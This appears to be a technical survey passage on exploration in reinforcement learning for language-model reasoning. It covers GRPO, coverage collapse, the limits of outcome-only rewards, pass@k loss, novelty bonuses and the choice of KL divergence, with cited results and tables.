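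GRPO is a variant of PPO that uses the group's average reward instead of a second network that predicts rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the answers were sampled. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before clipping takes effect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster.

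### When almost every answer is wrong

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in 43% of groups when the model solves the question once in ten tries. When it solves the question once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct answer.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) reports training runs of 700 steps, each using 256 questions with eight answers per question. On the medium-difficulty set of 3,840 questions, the model answers each question about 370 times. If its success rate on a question stays at one in 10,000, it has about a 4% chance of producing even one correct answer to that question during the whole run. Progress on such a question therefore depends on whether training on other questions raises this success rate.

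The problem would remain even if training used the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. If a model has success rate p, the gradient of its average reward with respect to the log-odds of success is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.0001 when p is one in 10,000, so the exact update is about 2,500 times smaller in the second case.

Even a model that starts with a reasonable success rate can lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In their one-prompt example, the base model gives an optimal reply at least one time in six. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, still needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best reward, even with exact gradients. In the first phase of training, the average reward rises steadily while the optimal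 reply becomes exponentially rare.

REINFORCE can make the best reply less likely even as it raises the average reward. Suppose the best reply has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a good reply has reward 0.9 and probability 2/3, and a bad reply has reward 0 and probability 1/6. The average reward is 0.77. REINFORCE changes the logarithm of each reply's weight in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.039 for the best reply and 0.089 for the good one. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the best reply's probability falls slightly.

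The collapse requires intermediate rewards. If there is only one question and every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward equals the probability of a correct answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls. But a network that answers many questions can still improve on common ones while getting worse on rare ones.

A fixed KL penalty does not prevent the collapse in the construction by Huang and colleagues. To allow a policy within ε of the highest reward, the penalty strength 1/η must be at most of order ε, which is too weak to keep the policy near the base model. They instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly replace the reference with the latest policy, as *Scaling Up RL* did in practice. Each stage then makes a small, easy improvement. They proved that, for policies linear in fixed features, the total number of samples and gradient steps several such algorithms need depends on how often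 the base model gives optimal answers.

### One score for a whole sequence

A checker returns one score at the end of a solution that may contain hundreds of steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study how much harder exploration becomes when the learner sees only the total reward at the end and not the reward of each step. They consider a Markov decision process with H steps and total reward between 0 and 1, and aim to maximize this reward without a KL penalty.

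Their algorithm considers pairs of functions. One function, R, assigns a reward to each step, and the other, f, estimates the total future reward from each state and action. In each round, the algorithm chooses the pair that maximises

λ f(start) − (error of f as a value function for R) − (error of R's totals on the observed scores).

The first term is the optimism bonus. The learner then runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows the best policy under f for the first h steps and an arbitrary fixed policy after that. Changing the switching point helps the learner work out which steps earned the reward.

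The learner has to choose R and f together. If it first fits R to the scores and then applies optimism to f, a wrong R can keep it running episodes that never reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this method never finds a good policy.

The joint method finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of

C_cov d H³ / ε²

episodes, up to logarithms, where d measures the size of the function classes and C_cov is coverability, here defined over states and actions. This is only about H times the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees every step's reward. The bound requires Bellman completeness, and the optimisation is generally intractable.

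Text generation allows a simpler version because adding a token to a text produces exactly one new text. The reward of a step is then the value before it minus the value after it, so f alone predicts the final score. The learner needs only one function, one episode per round and no completeness assumption. But its bound grows like H⁴, which is 10¹² for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Treating the whole answer as one action avoids the H⁴ factor, but coverability may then be very large.

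Outcome-only feedback can also require exponentially more episodes than per-step feedback. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems with known transitions and rewards described by d parameters. With a reward after each step, order d²/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of optimal. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d to find a policy within 0.1 of optimal with probability 3/4. This is consistent with the upper bound, because coverability can also be exponential in d.

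The algorithm extends to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. It compares each episode with one from the fixed policy and replaces the squared error on scores with the logistic loss. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, so the bonus becomes the predicted improvement over the fixed policy. The bound has the same order as for scores, but it omits a constant that depends on the scale of the rewards. Earlier results for learners with a fixed, weak opponent suggest that this constant can be exponential in the reward range.

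### More accurate on one try, less successful on many

Researchers measure the variety of a model's solutions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. Suppose a model solves one question half the time and another 1% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two rates to 95% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% but pass@256 falls to 51%.

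*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) reports such a loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write database queries. On the Bird benchmark, GRPO without a KL penalty raised the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer from 42.4% to 58.5% but lowered pass@16 from 75.0% to 67.7%. The effect depends on the model and the task. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the average pass@k over seven mathematics benchmarks from 65.4% to 67.7%, although it lowered pass@64 on the two hardest, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

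The loss also appears on the training questions. Song and colleagues compared the answers a model gave during training with an equal number sampled from the untrained model. The model being trained solved new questions faster at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more in total. The model being trained also gave fewer different answers to questions it had not yet solved. Those questions provide no reward signal, so if the model learned each question separately, it would keep answering them as before. The reduction in variety must therefore spread from questions the model has already solved.

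The objective itself does little to preserve a variety of solutions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains that every policy that is always correct has the same average reward, whether it produces one solution or a thousand. Among these policies, a KL penalty favors those closer to the base model. As the penalty weakens, the best policy approaches the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of its correct ones unchanged.

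But a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, and a weak penalty can then favour a much narrower policy. The paper gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The two policies' KL divergences imply that the narrow policy does better on the penalised objective once η exceeds about 16.

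### Bonuses for rarely seen answers

A language model can write an astronomical number of solutions, but most mathematics questions lead it to few final answers. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with many samples. They therefore count final answers and add to each advantage a multiple of

b(x, a) = min{ 1, 1/√N(x, a) },

where N(x, a) is how often the model has already given answer a to question x. The bonus provides a signal even when all the answers in a group are wrong.

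Applying UCB directly in this way helped models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. In a bandit with noisy rewards, repeated trials improve the estimate of an arm's value, whereas here one check is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to answers already known to be wrong harms generalisation.

Their second version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus until the fourth time the model gives it and a negative one after that. Groups in which every answer is correct get no bonus, since otherwise the model would learn to avoid a correct answer that it had given often. Subtracting a constant does not change the average gradient, as the paper acknowledges, so UCB-Con's advantage over the plain bonus probably comes from the exception for all-correct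 groups or from less noisy updates.

A third version, Batch, ignores history and penalises each answer according to how many others in the same group match it. Counting answers over the whole run encourages the model to find new ones, but the final policy may still give only one answer. Batch encourages variety within each group, which is closer to what pass@k measures.

The table shows percentage scores at the end of training, averaged over four sets of competition questions and three random seeds. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32.

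| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, easy training set | Llama-3.1-8B, medium | Qwen-2.5-7B, easy | Qwen-2.5-7B, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

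Of these four methods, Batch had the highest pass@32 in every setting. Another variant, which subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group, did slightly better than Batch with Qwen on the medium set, at 60.3%. Some of the gains are small compared with the variation between seeds, which reached 3.4 points for GRPO's pass@32 on the medium set. Stopping early would also have helped, since GRPO's best checkpoint on that set had a pass@32 of 47.4%, higher than any method's final score with Llama.

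To support counting answers, Song and colleagues analyze a bandit model in which K solutions lead to only m answers. If the learner learns nothing about other solutions from each trial, regret can be of order min(T, K), so the small number of answers does not help. If the learner knows every solution that leads to an answer after seeing that answer once, regret falls to order √(mT log T). This assumption makes the problem much easier, because the learner can rule out all solutions that lead to known wrong answers.

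A language model cannot do this reliably, and the bonus applies only to answers that it has already produced. One experiment trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 tries. Llama solved more of them with the bonuses than with GRPO, but training on these questions did not meaningfully improve its performance on the test questions.

### Bonuses from hidden states

Counting works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so it does not help with proofs or code, where correct solutions can differ in almost every line. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations instead. Its method, RepExp, represents each answer by a vector h of averaged last-layer activations, much as DEPO does.

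For a group of answers h₁, …, h_k, the reward of answer i becomes its correctness plus a multiple of

h_iᵀ ( λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ )⁻¹ h_i.

This is the square of the elliptical bonus of linear bandits, except that the matrix includes the answer itself and covers only the current group. If λ is small, seven answers have the same vector of length 1, and the eighth points in an unrelated direction, the bonus is about 0.14 for each of the seven and close to 1 for the eighth. The bonus does not depend on earlier groups, so the model can receive it again for an idea that has failed many times.

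Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without training, using it to choose which answers from a large pool to check. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, it was more than 50% more efficient than random choice on four tasks, measured by the number of checks needed to find a correct answer. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations distinguish ideas less well. In a test on protein sequences that used computer predictions instead of laboratory work, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7.

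When used in training, RepExp helped mainly at large k. On AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RepExp solved as many questions with 80 tries per question as the GRPO version did with 256. On MATH and GSM8K, RepExp kept or improved the base model's success at large k, while GRPO reduced it. These gains came with a limited loss at small k. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and a simpler method that gives more reward to unlikely correct answers did slightly better there until k reached 64.

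A bonus for unusual answers can move the model away from its usual mistakes, but it does not indicate which unusual answers are correct. Choosing diverse answers stopped helping when the sampling temperature was raised to 1.5, probably because incoherent text also looks novel.

### Changing the divergence

Another remedy is to use a penalty that preserves the base model's solutions. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over the new policy's answers, so a solution the model has stopped giving hardly affects the estimate. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers and grows large when the new policy gives any of them very low probability.

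Li and colleagues apply this idea in a method called DPH-RL. They first sample eight answers to each training question from the base model. Questions that it solves reliably (at least six times out of eight for Llama) go into a retention set, where training uses only the divergence. Training on the remaining questions uses only the reward. Because the base model's answers are stored, it does not have to run as a reference model during training.

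The table gives percentage scores. The first five rows are for Llama trained on database queries, and the last two are for models trained on mathematics. Averages combine pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64 scores on several benchmarks.

| Test | Base | GRPO | Reverse KL | DPH, forward KL | DPH, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one answer | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Bird, pass@16 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
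| Spider, one answer | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| Spider, pass@16 | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics, average | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama, mathematics training | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen, mathematics training | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

On Bird, the benchmark closest to the training data, reverse KL did nearly as well as the alternatives at pass@16. The clearest difference was on unrelated mathematics, where reverse KL lost 12 points and the two DPH versions lost almost nothing. On both database benchmarks, every method in the table still scored below the base model at pass@16.

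These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the divergence itself. With stored answers, minimising forward KL is the same as ordinary supervised training on correct answers from the base model, so the method may work mainly because it keeps training the model on answers it could already produce. When Li and colleagues used every question for both purposes, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the base model, but accuracy on a single answer fell to 57.4%.

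In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train directly towards the filtered model, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. In experiments on formal proofs in Lean, versions near forward KL had the highest pass@256 of the methods tested, while versions near reverse KL had higher pass@1. A developer can therefore choose between them based on how many attempts the finished model will have.

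*SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that reverse KL leaves rare lines of reasoning effectively inaccessible. The exponential formula partly supports this, because it leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged. But when a rare line of reasoning is the only correct one, a weak KL penalty allows its probability to rise almost to one, and the difficulty is finding it.

### Recipes with and without a KL penalty

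Current recipes differ in how they handle the penalty, and Huang and colleagues note that even leading open models optimise different objectives. Several reasoning models had already dropped the penalty in 2025. *DeepTool* (2026) sets its strength to zero, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because the policy and a reference model did not fit together in the memory of two H100 processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

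Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. In small experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a sequence. The penalty in those experiments was measured from the policy that had generated the latest answers and was meant to limit drift between batches. *ARMOR* (2026) found that, in continued training, fixed penalties of strength up to 0.1 did not prevent eventual collapse, while a strength of 1 prevented it but stopped progress. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps a penalty but measures it from a moving average of recent policies.

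These choices determine which theorems apply. Without a penalty, η is infinite, so the logarithmic regret bounds and the guarantees for greedy sampling give no information. Only the results for plain reward still apply, such as the √T bounds and those of Chen and colleagues.

A very weak penalty makes little practical difference to exploration. Song and colleagues use a strength of 0.001, or η = 1,000. Under Ji and colleagues' rule, the logarithmic rate for K separate actions begins only after about η²K trials. For 50 possible answers to one question, that is 50 million trials, compared with about 370 in the training run. The penalty also guarantees a minimum level of exploration, but this is e^(−η) times the reference probability, which is far too small to matter. At a strength of 0.04, which *Target Policy Optimization* uses for its GRPO baseline, the rule still requires about 31,000 trials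 per question.

The regret bounds also assume a fixed π_ref, so they do not cover training in which the reference policy changes. One could apply them separately to each stage between resets, where the penalty can be strong enough for the fast rate to hold, but the stages' regrets would be measured against different objectives, and their sum would not bound the loss in plain reward. Huang and colleagues analyze the whole sequence of stages, though only for simplified algorithms and policies that are linear in fixed features.

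Even recipes with a fixed penalty only approximate the objective in the theorems. They estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Song and colleagues note that the usual GRPO estimator gives a biased gradient, which in their setting reduces forward KL instead of reverse KL. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the estimator to remove the bias. Without such a correction, a developer who chooses reverse KL may be training with a different divergence.
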